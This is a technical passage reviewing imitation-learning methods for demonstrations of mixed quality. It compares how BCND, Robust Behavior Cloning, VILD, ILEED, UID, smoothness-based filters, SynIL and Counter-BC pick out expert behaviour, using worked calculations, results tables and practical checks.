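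Wang and colleagues write that BCND needs "50% optimal data" and attribute the claim to Sasaki and Yamashina. The BCND paper gives no such figure. It describes the slip probability only as "small", and its stated limitation depends on whether the highest peak lies nearer the expert's mode or the non-expert's, not on who supplies most of the data. According to the paper, failure could come from a large slip probability or from a non-expert distribution with higher kurtosis, here meaning a sharper peak. Half is the correct threshold for one consistent expert against one equally consistent mistake, but not in general, since BCND fell behind plain cloning in the Ant experiment only below 25%.

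Elsewhere in their paper, Wang and colleagues describe the problem more accurately, as non-optimal demonstrations occupying the main mode. But other papers also state the condition in terms of a majority. *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning* (Sojib, Arthanat and Begum, 2026) describes BCND as relying on most demonstrations being of high quality, and Sagheb and Losey say that it falls short if the majority of the dataset is not expert behaviour. Someone who relied on these descriptions could reject BCND for data with many different mistakes, where it might work well, or trust it for data in which expert behaviour is the majority but has a lower peak than the mistakes.

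The Ant experiment also included WGAIL, an adversarial method that derives its weights from the policy and classifier it is training. WGAIL performed best when 50% of the data was optimal, but its performance fell quickly as that share decreased. Below 25%, it was about level with GAIL, which uses no weights. Wang and colleagues point out that both BCND and WGAIL estimate data quality from the state of their own training, so heavily contaminated data can corrupt the estimates as well as the policy.

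### How much the expert's actions vary

With continuous actions, even a large expert majority can have the lower peak. Suppose the expert supplies a share α of the actions in a state, and its commands have s times the standard deviation of the non-experts' in each of d dimensions. If both distributions are Gaussian, the expert's peak has

[α/(1 − α)] / s^d

times the height of the non-experts' peak. Raising a Gaussian density to the power k also narrows it, and the area under the result is proportional to the standard deviation raised to the power −d(k − 1). If the two groups hardly overlap, the ratio of expert to non-expert probability in round k is therefore

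[α/(1 − α)]^k / s^(d(k − 1)).

The table applies both formulas to an expert with 80% of the data and twice the spread of its rival.

| Action dimensions | Height of the expert's peak relative to the rival's | Expert's share in round five |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 98% |
| 2 | 1 | 80% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 20% |
| 7 | 0.03 | Less than 0.001% |

With seven action dimensions, as in the Can task, an expert who supplied 80% of the data would no longer have the higher peak if their commands varied only about 22% more than the rival's in each dimension. An expert's commands could well vary more, because a skilled operator adjusts to small differences that a beginner ignores.

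Unlike the flexible policy, a single Gaussian can't represent a narrow second peak. Suppose again that there are three dimensions, with standard deviations of 0.2 for the expert and 0.1 for the rival, and that their centres are one unit apart along one axis. The fitted Gaussian is centred much closer to the expert, who supplies most of the data, so the first reweighting raises the expert's share from 80% to 91%. With the flexible policy, it lowers the share to 67%. Here a more expressive policy, usually an advantage in imitation, would let a small, precise group of non-experts dominate the weighted data.

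In the original BCND experiments, replacing expert actions with a constant action of zero, a mistake that never varied, led to worse results than replacing them with random actions. Sasaki and Yamashina relate this to the limitation they had stated, since the main mode of the mixture might be near zero. The expert supplied at least half of the actions in every test, and its share at a given slip probability was the same for both kinds of replacement. A shortage of expert data therefore can't explain why the constant action did more damage.

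Their explanation is tentative, and a calculation for a single Gaussian supports only part of it. Suppose the expert's command has mean 0.8 and standard deviation 0.1, and half of the recorded actions are slips. If the slips are uniform between −1 and 1, the first reweighting raises the expert's share from 50% to 56%. If they are all zero, the share stays at 50%, so the method makes no progress. But if only 30% of the actions are slips, the fitted mean reaches about 0.76 by round three when the slips are all zero, almost as high as when they are uniform. In this simple model, a constant mistake harms the fit mainly when it is nearly as common as the correct action.

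Constant actions also occur outside artificial test cases. Sojib and colleagues list prolonged pauses among the typical features of non-expert demonstrations, along with oscillations, abrupt movements and repeated trial and error. If the recorded action is a movement command, a pause is recorded as the same near-zero command at every step, so a beginner who hesitates adds steps that all have the same action. The actions in oscillations and abrupt corrections vary more, so reweighting has a better chance of removing them.

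### Hard states

Experts can supply the most common action in most states but not in the few that decide whether the task succeeds. For example, a task might have 20 decisions. In 19 of them, experts supply 70% of the recorded actions, a single competing habit supplies the rest, and the robot can correct any mistake later. In the remaining one, experts supply only 40%, and a mistake ruins the attempt.

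A plain clone takes the expert's action in 68.5% of all decisions, and BCND raises this to 94%. But the probability of getting the critical decision right falls from 40% to 12%, and so does the success rate. The expert share averaged over whole datasets would not reveal this drop.

Demonstrations by people may often have this structure. Everyone can move an arm across an empty table, so skilled and unskilled operators differ most on the difficult parts of a task. Beginners also get into some difficult states, such as the misaligned gripper, more often than experts do. Sasaki and Yamashina's slip model leaves out this kind of noise.

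Chen and colleagues describe a related danger in robot manipulation. Most recorded steps move the arm from place to place and only a few cover the essential grasp, so a filter that removes unusual data might remove the grasp. Their method tries to avoid this by compressing the data with neural networks and comparing each sample only with its nearest neighbours. It then treats the most typical-looking half of the states and half of the actions as reliable, assuming that at least half of the data is clean.

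One experiment varied the trusted fraction on FetchPick, a task in which a robot arm has to lift an object to a target. Noise affected only about 20% of the states and 20% of the actions.

| Fraction trusted | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 90% | 53.8% |
| 70% | 84.6% |
| 50% | 90.5% |
| 40% | 32.6% |
| 30% | 3.0% |

A stricter filter helped at first because it excluded more of the noise. Below 50% the policy collapsed, even though a filter that works well should have found almost nothing but clean samples among the most typical 40%. The filter may have removed essential but unusual steps, or left too little data to train the models that repair the remaining samples. By our calculation from the numbers of discarded pairs, the method trusted both the state and the action in 2,638 of the 10,000 pairs at the 50% setting, but in only 993 at the 30% setting. Like BCND, this method treats typical data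 as good data, and the experiment shows how abruptly that can fail when the selection becomes too narrow.

### Missing rivals and human operators

The original experiments rarely tested these methods on a single consistent, mediocre habit. Most of the slips in BCND's demonstrations were random, and the exception, an action of zero, was a failure to act rather than a poor technique. RIL-Co's non-expert data came from five different policies, and Wang and colleagues used three. A group of operators who all learned the same slow or clumsy technique would be a harder test, because their actions would agree with one another and often complete the task.

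Sagheb and Losey's simulated demonstrators don't fill this gap, since all of them took the optimal action plus some kind of noise. Their average rewards were similar to those of the study's 20 human participants (13.1 versus 12.3 when crossing an intersection, and 26.6 versus 30.3 when balancing a pole). But Sagheb and Losey warn that similar rewards do not mean similar mistakes. Random errors can lose as much reward as a single repeated error, but reweighting would help with random errors and do harm when the same error is repeated.

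Park and Levine (2026), in *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, note that researchers who clone human demonstrations report several odd effects that often don't appear with scripted demonstrations, partly because scripts don't behave like people. To address this, they introduce OCBench, a set of simulated manipulation tasks whose scripted policies copy key properties of human demonstrations. Such scripts might also let researchers vary how common a shared habit is while keeping everything else fixed.

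They mention that cloned policies often keep improving as overfitting increases, which could matter for BCND. A policy that has memorised its training data gives a high likelihood to every recorded action, whether common or rare. The amount of training that produces the best clone might therefore produce weights that no longer distinguish between actions. Averaging its five networks gives BCND some protection. This is an inference, and none of the experiments described here tests it.

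The most useful evidence on how BCND handles people of different skill levels comes from robomimic's six operators. An appendix by Sagheb and Losey gives the percentage by which their method, Counter-BC, outperformed each of the others. Dividing Counter-BC's ratio to plain cloning by its ratio to BCND gives an estimate of how BCND compared with plain cloning.

| Task | Counter-BC over plain cloning | Counter-BC over BCND | Implied gain of BCND over plain cloning |
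|---|---|---|---|
| Intersection | 10% | 9% | About 1% |
| Pole balancing | 39% | 38% | About 1% |
| Can, six operators | 21% | 11% | About 9% |
| Car racing | 2,370% | 563% | About 270% |

The Can row is the most relevant because people gave all its demonstrations. The other tasks included simulated demonstrators, and the racing figures are so large mainly because plain cloning scored very low. On Can, BCND's success rate was about 9% higher than plain cloning's in relative terms, so a rate of 50% would become about 54.5%. The estimate is rough because it comes from rounded percentages and depends on how Sagheb and Losey averaged them.

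BCND seems to have helped a little with the six operators, even though the inexperienced pair contributed many steps. Perhaps the experienced and adequate pairs acted alike in most states, or the inexperienced operators made different mistakes from each other. We can't tell from a success rate which explanation is right, or whether BCND learned some shared mistakes but gained more elsewhere. The comparison also lacks an average of plain clones, which would show how much of any gain came from the weights.

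Wang and colleagues ran a smaller test with ten recordings of people fitting a nut onto a peg, about 5,000 steps in total. They counted three of the recordings as optimal, based on accumulated reward. After 3 million steps of practice in the simulator, their method, UID, did better than the four others tested. Ten recordings are too few to establish how the result depends on the operators' habits, and the experiment did not vary the share of optimal demonstrations.

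The Layman2 dataset from Sojib and colleagues could provide a harder test. It contains 600 demonstrations by 15 non-experts of varying ability, 300 for each of the Can and Square tasks. These demonstrations are longer and more varied than robomimic's, with more trial and error. Sojib and colleagues used them to compare ways of ranking demonstrations, not to test BCND. Since Layman2 and robomimic both have quality labels, researchers could raise the share of the weakest operators step by step and see where BCND falls behind plain cloning, as Wang and colleagues did with simulated policies.

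### Taking the median of small batches

Liu, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Imitation Learning from Corrupted Demonstrations*, use a method whose guarantee holds even if the mistakes aren't scattered. They assume that an adversary may replace a fraction ε of the expert's state–action pairs with anything, including many copies of the same mistake.

The Robust Behavior Cloning method builds on an old statistical estimator called the median of means. The estimator finds an average from contaminated numbers by dividing them at random into small batches, averaging each batch, and taking the median of those averages. An extreme value can distort its own batch's average, but it can't move the median far as long as most batches are clean.

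For cloning, the numbers are losses. Let ℓ_j(π) be the average of −log π(a|s) over batch j. The method looks for the policy π that solves

minimise over π, maximise over π': median over j of [ℓ_j(π) − ℓ_j(π')].

The second policy, π', is trained to fit the data better than π in the median batch. At each training step, the algorithm divides the data into new random batches, calculates the difference in loss between the two policies on each batch, and updates both policies using only the batch with the median difference. This requires evaluating the whole dataset at every step, though Liu and colleagues report running times comparable to plain cloning.

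Each batch must contain at most 1/(3ε) pairs so that at least two thirds of the batches are clean. N pairs include εN corrupted ones and form at least 3εN batches of this size, so at most a third of the batches are corrupted even if every corrupted pair lands in a different batch. A batch can have three pairs at ε = 10%, but only one at ε = 20%.

The paper's batch rule also implies a stricter limit than its definition, which allows any ε below 50%. A batch must contain at least one pair, so 1/(3ε) must be at least 1, and ε can be at most one third. The expert must therefore supply at least two thirds of the data for the theorem's conditions to hold. Liu and colleagues don't state this limit. Setting the batch size also requires an upper estimate of ε, which an unlabelled dataset doesn't provide.

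Within that range, the theorem bounds the average squared distance between the learned policy and the expert's by a multiple of

log(|Π|/δ)/N + τ,

with a probability that approaches one as δ shrinks. Here |Π| is the number of candidate policies, which must be finite and include the expert's, and τ is the value that the objective reaches at the end of training. The first term vanishes as the dataset grows, as it does for plain cloning on clean data. The second includes a part proportional to ε and any error from imperfect optimisation, so more data does not guarantee that the policy converges to the expert's.

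The average is over the states the expert visits, which leaves the problem of hard states unsolved. Suppose the critical state accounts for 5% of the data, non-experts supply 60% of the actions there, and everything else is clean. Then only 3% of the dataset is corrupted, well within the limit. But a policy that was always wrong in the critical state and perfect everywhere else would have an average squared error of about 0.05, the same order of magnitude as ε, so the theorem doesn't rule it out.

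Liu and colleagues tested the method on four simulated locomotion tasks with 60,000 pairs and up to 20% corruption. The corrupted actions were either uniformly random or set at random to −1 or +1, the limits of the allowed range. Robust Behavior Cloning nearly matched the expert across these levels and outperformed BCND. In another test with 15% corruption, it almost equalled cloning on clean data, even with small datasets.

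They give two reasons for BCND's weaker results. If corrupted pairs get large weights in one round, the next round increases their influence. And if a genuine, informative action has a low likelihood, BCND wrongly reduces its weight. Both reasons are plausible, but the experiments don't isolate them. The experiments also don't include a single shared habit, although the theorem covers that case, because even the extreme actions varied at random between opposite limits.

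The two methods suit different kinds of contamination. Robust Behavior Cloning has a guarantee against a small group of non-experts who all make the same precise mistake, which can cause a flexible version of BCND to fail. BCND has no comparable guarantee, but it matched the expert on pooled data in which more than half the actions were random, far above the one-third limit.

If mistakes can be arbitrary, no method that relies only on the recorded actions can guarantee recovering the expert's behaviour when more than half of the demonstrations are mistaken. Suppose 60% of the demonstrators always choose A and 40% always choose B. The dataset is the same whether A is the skilled action and B the mistake, or the other way round. A learner that recovers the expert in one case must fail in the other, unless it has some evidence of skill besides how often people choose each action.

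## What else could single out the expert

The argument about A and B extends to any dataset, however detailed. Two worlds can have identical recordings but different hidden rewards, so that the skilled group in one is the mediocre group in the other. A learning rule that uses only the data will pick the first group's behaviour with the same probability q in both worlds. It is therefore right with probability q in one and 1 − q in the other, and these can't both exceed 1/2.

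Adding the operators' names to the data doesn't help, since the names are also the same in both worlds. Practice in the environment doesn't help either unless it comes with some sign of success, because commands move the arm and the can in the same way whichever group is skilled. To do better than chance, a method has to assume that one world is more plausible than the other. BCND assumes that the most common behaviour is the skilled one, while several other methods make different assumptions.

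### Noise around a shared intention

VILD, which Tangkaratt and colleagues tested on ten simulated demonstrators, assumes that everyone intends to do the right thing and that people differ only in how precisely they do it. In each state, demonstrator k picks an action a from the optimal policy but executes

u = a + Gaussian noise with covariance C_k.

A small C_k means high skill. The method must know who recorded each demonstration, though not how good that person is.

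VILD estimates the covariances together with a reward function. For a precise demonstrator, it infers an intended action close to the recorded one. For an imprecise demonstrator, the inferred action shifts towards actions with higher reward under the current reward function. VILD then trains a policy on this reward with reinforcement learning. One version also samples the precise demonstrators' data more often.

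On Ant, VILD scored 3,719, about as much as the three demonstrators who performed well, compared with 209 for GAIL. Most of the gain over GAIL came from sampling the precise demonstrators more often, as VILD scored only 1,426 without it. The noise model didn't have to be exactly right, since VILD still scored 3,396 when the noise grew with the size of the movement, as it does in people. VILD also ranked the demonstrators accurately by skill.

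The weakness is that VILD treats consistency as skill. Suppose a skilled operator's command averages 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.3, while another operator holds still, with a standard deviation of 0.02 around zero. If both must have the same intention, the maximum-likelihood estimate puts it near zero and gives the skilled operator a standard deviation of about 0.85. This happens even if the skilled operator supplies three quarters of the data. (The calculation covers one state and leaves out the reward function.)

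### Skill that carries over between states

Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, also use the demonstrators' identities. Their method, ILEED, gives demonstrator i an expertise level ρ_i(s) between 0 and 1 in each state. With discrete actions, it models that person's behaviour as

ρ_i(s) π*(a|s) + (1 − ρ_i(s))/(number of actions),

where π* is the optimal policy. Someone with an expertise of 1 follows π*, and someone with an expertise of 0 acts at random. To calculate the level, ILEED multiplies a list of the skills that the state requires by a list of the person's abilities, adds up the products and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1. It learns both lists and the policy by maximising the likelihood of the data.

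Experts make 27% of the visits to the misaligned-gripper state. If ILEED learned from this state alone, it would mistakenly choose grasping, because treating grasping as optimal gives an average log loss of 0.55, against 0.59 for realigning. It would switch to realigning once experts made about 34% of the visits. Realigning becomes the most common action only at 43%, so the identities can help ILEED recover some expert actions that BCND would suppress.

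The larger benefit comes from other states. On the open approach, the experts' choices fit an expertise of exactly 0.9, and the non-experts' choices fit an expertise of 0. If each person has a single expertise level and most of the data come from open approaches, ILEED would treat the non-experts' grasps as random and learn from the experts, who realign. This works if the people who are good at the easy part are also good at the hard part.

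Even when the model is correct, the data may not determine the optimal policy. If someone chooses A 80% of the time and B otherwise, the optimal policy could be to choose A 80% of the time, if their expertise is 1, or to always choose A, if their expertise is 0.6. Beliaev and colleagues prove that ILEED can recover the optimal policy uniquely if it knows which skills each state requires and these requirements overlap enough between states. In practice, ILEED has to learn these requirements too.

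In one test in a small grid world with moving obstacles, one demonstrator followed a trained policy 99% of the time and nine acted at random 99% of the time. ILEED scored 0.91 and plain cloning 0.18. However, cloning reached only 0.63 when all ten demonstrators were competent, so bad demonstrations don't account for the whole gap. The expert's action was still the most common, because the random demonstrators spread their choices evenly. With seven possible actions, it would make up about 24% of the data and each alternative about 13%. BCND's power formula would raise that 24% to 78% after five rounds.

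People's demonstrations give a less clear result. The table compares ILEED with recurrent cloning on robomimic's Square task.

| Operators | Recurrent cloning | ILEED |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced pair | 39.3% | 46.7% |
| Adequate pair | 45.3% | 53.3% |
| Experienced pair | 66.0% | 72.7% |
| Inexperienced and experienced | 73.3% | 77.3% |
| All six | 78.0% | 78.0% |

ILEED gained most when both operators had similar skill and nothing when all six operators were included. If it helped mainly by separating good operators from bad ones, we would expect its largest gains on groups with mixed skill. Its skill estimates may still be useful. On chess endgames, they rose with the players' ratings across five groups, although only from 0.921 to 0.933.

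ILEED fails when the mediocre operators are consistent everywhere. It models poor performance only as randomness, so it cannot represent a person who reliably does the wrong thing. Beliaev and colleagues acknowledge that their model of suboptimal behaviour is simple and propose richer ones as future work.

### Resemblance to an untrained learner

UID, the method that Wang and colleagues compared with BCND on Ant, needs no identities, but the learner must practise in the environment. UID assumes that the learner starts out bad, so the demonstrations most like the learner's early behaviour are probably the weaker ones. The classifier treats the demonstrations as unlabelled data, subtracts a fraction m of the learner's behaviour from them, and uses the remainder as the positive class.

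Suppose 40% of the demonstrated behaviour is expert, 10% of the learner's own behaviour is expert, and m is 0.5. Subtracting m times the learner's behaviour from the demonstrations leaves 0.40 − 0.05 = 0.35 of expert behaviour and 0.60 − 0.45 = 0.15 of non-expert behaviour, so the positive class is 70% expert. The learner therefore at first moves towards the expert behaviour, although it is the minority of the demonstrations.

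It may not keep going in that direction. With a perfect classifier, the reward in UID's GAIL version works out as

log[ρ'(s,a)/ρ_π(s,a)] − log m,

where ρ' is the density of the demonstrations and ρ_π the learner's. Once the learner is 40% expert, both kinds of behaviour earn the same reward, and it has no reason to improve further. Its resting point is the whole mixture, as with ordinary GAIL. This derivation fits Wang and colleagues' own analysis, in which the learner gradually covers more and more of the demonstrations. UID's advantage in experiments, including the small test with human recordings, must then come from something the ideal case leaves out, such as limited networks or training that stops early.

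The starting assumption is also doubtful for human data because human beginners don't behave much like an untrained network. RIL-Co's first pseudo-labels are doubtful for the same reason.

### Smooth and coordinated movement

Other methods score the movement itself. *Learning from the Best* (Kulkarni, Dhar and Cui, 2026) ranks whole demonstrations by smoothness and trains on the smoothest. It relies on motor control research, which found that skilled people move with few abrupt changes in acceleration. One of its scores, spectral arc length (SAL), breaks the gripper's speed into frequencies and measures how long and jagged the resulting curve is. The other, trajectory-envelope distance (TED), measures how far the path strays from a smoothed copy of itself. TED smooths the phases before and after each contact separately, so that a necessary jolt at the grasp doesn't count as clumsiness.

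On Transport, a two-armed robomimic task, a policy trained on the 50 smoothest demonstrations, as measured by SAL, succeeded 55% of the time, compared with 39% for a policy trained on all 300. On Square, training on the smoothest 50 gave 72% success when they were ranked by SAL and 75% when ranked by TED, compared with 76% for the full data. When a real robot pushed a block, training on the smoothest 100 of 200 demonstrations, ranked by TED, gave 88% success, while training on random halves averaged 59%. Kulkarni and colleagues assume that someone has already removed failed attempts, and they warn that a demonstration can be smooth without being good.

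Sojib and colleagues propose a similar score, the total spectral power of the gripper's position over time. Removing the half of the Layman2 demonstrations that scored worst raised success on Can from 31% to 86%. They also asked five older adults to teach a pretrained robot model to open a microwave. Dropping 40% of each person's demonstrations raised the average success rate from 15% to 38%.

Smoothness may not explain these large gains. By Parseval's theorem, the total power over all frequencies is proportional to the number of steps times the sum of the squared positions, so the score probably favours short demonstrations. Shuffling the steps would leave this total unchanged, so the score as defined cannot measure smoothness.

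*Smoothness Ranks Skill, Not Success* (Bassi, 2026) found that duration also explains most of SAL's apparent success. The first three columns of the table give the probability that a score ranks a better demonstration above a worse one, with 0.5 meaning no information. The first two columns compare robomimic's experienced and inexperienced operators on Can. The third compares successes with failures in machine-generated Can data, where every attempt lasts 150 steps. The last column gives the success rate of a policy trained on the best-scoring half of the machine-generated data.

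| Score | Skill, all durations | Skill, similar durations | Success | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAL | 0.95 | 0.63 | 0.45 | 33.2% |
| TED | 0.56 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 24.0% |
| Average jerk | 0.58 | 0.90 | 0.71 | 33.2% |
| Duration alone | 0.96 | 0.49 | 0.50 | – |

A random half of the data gave 36.0%, so filtering by TED did more harm than choosing at random. Successful attempts in these data involve large movements that a smooth curve fits poorly, whereas many failures consist of hovering near one spot. Average jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, detected this hovering better than TED did. Selecting by jerk didn't help the cloned policy in the table, but a diffusion policy succeeded 21.2% of the time with it, compared with 11.6% for a random half.

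Some caution is necessary because Bassi wrote his own version of TED, and the comparison at similar durations includes only seven demonstrations by inexperienced operators. The machine-generated data also contain failures, which Kulkarni and colleagues exclude, but a method for unlabelled data can't assume that somebody has already separated successes from failures.

Duration may still be a reasonable sign of skill when every demonstration succeeds. But it may not be a good way to choose training data, since training on the shortest quarter of the Square demonstrations worked no better than training on a random quarter in Xu and colleagues' experiment.

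*SynIL* (Tanaka, Kutsuzawa and colleagues, 2026) scores coordination instead. It cuts demonstrations into short windows and measures how well a few combined patterns explain all the changes in the robot's state and actions. Standing still would score well on this measure alone, so it adds a bonus for variation. It then trains a reward model on these scores and uses it in offline reinforcement learning to favour some recorded actions over others without discarding any demonstration.

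On the six operators' Can data, SynIL succeeded in 94.0% of trials, compared with 56.7% for plain cloning. On Square, the rates were 49.3% and 24.0%. Coordination scores alone may not explain these gains, since the reinforcement-learning step also uses later rewards. Tanaka and colleagues concede that a repeated failure can be highly coordinated while a good recovery is not. They also chose the size of the variation bonus by comparing the scores with true rewards, so the tuning used quality information.

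### Intended actions near the recorded one

Counter-BC (Sagheb and Losey) assumes that the demonstrator meant to take some action within a set distance of the recorded one. For each recorded action, it uses the learner's likelihood to divide a fixed total weight among the actions within that distance. A large group therefore can't take weight from a smaller group whose actions are farther away than that.

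In the misaligned-gripper state, Counter-BC's result depends on the distance chosen. If the distance is too small to cover both realigning and grasping, Counter-BC roughly preserves the clone's 39/61 split, which avoids the sharpening BCND causes but doesn't correct the mistake. If the distance covers both actions, every recorded pair gives them the same two weights, whichever action the operator took. The counts then no longer influence the policy's choice between them, and the result depends on which action the policy already favoured. Counter-BC suits small errors of execution, which explains why it did well when noise affected every action. Choosing the distance requires some idea of how large those errors are.

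### Checks before trusting the weights

A practitioner can run the following checks on a dataset before relying on BCND's weights. The checks come from the calculations in earlier sections, and none of the experiments described here tests them as a procedure.

The first step is to check whether people act differently in the same situation, which can be done by taking a sample of recorded states, finding the most similar states in other demonstrations, and plotting the actions for each group. If the actions form a single cluster with some scatter, reweighting has no rival behaviours to choose between, although it will still narrow the policy. If they form two or more clusters, reweighting will probably favour one. The most useful states to examine are those where the policy changes most between the first and last rounds. If the operators' identities are available, counting how many people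 contribute to each cluster also helps, since one hesitant operator can produce hundreds of nearly identical steps.

The next check is to save the weights after every round and add them up by cluster, which shows which behaviour the method is choosing. In the misaligned-gripper state, grasping's share of the weight would rise every round. But the totals would be the same if grasping were correct, so this check can't establish whether the choice is right. Neither can counting clusters, because both checks use only the unlabelled data.

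Running the policies does provide new information, as long as their successes and failures are recorded. In the earlier example of a task with one critical decision, plain cloning succeeded 40% of the time and BCND 12%. With 20 trials of each, BCND would have fewer successes about 97% of the time. Smaller differences take far more trials to detect. A standard test would need nearly 2,000 trials of each policy to detect an improvement from 50% to 54.5%, roughly the gain implied for BCND on the six operators' data.

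Results also vary between training runs. In an earlier version of Bassi's experiment, with five runs per condition, filtering by any of the four scores seemed to produce a worse policy than not filtering. With ten runs, the evidence against SAL and jerk was no longer convincing. Starting the trials in a disputed state gives a more direct comparison. For example, one could start the robot in the misaligned position, make it realign in half of the trials and grasp in the other half, then let the same policy finish the task.

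Success labels on the demonstrations themselves can be even more useful when the data include failures. In Bassi's experiment, training only on the 716 successful attempts gave a success rate of 89.2%, far higher than with any of the smoothness scores. This label would be useless for robomimic's six operators because all 300 of their demonstrations succeeded.

If trials are too risky or expensive, someone who knows the task can inspect a few examples from each cluster. This takes much less work than grading the whole dataset, because one judgement about realigning and grasping applies to every similar visit. If reviewers are right 80% of the time and make their errors independently, a majority vote of five is right 94% of the time. Scored trials, success labels and inspection all reintroduce a quality signal, and so does using trial results to choose the number of rounds or the best checkpoint.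 Inspection is also limited by what the reviewers know about the task, and reviewers who learned the same bad habit as the operators would approve it.
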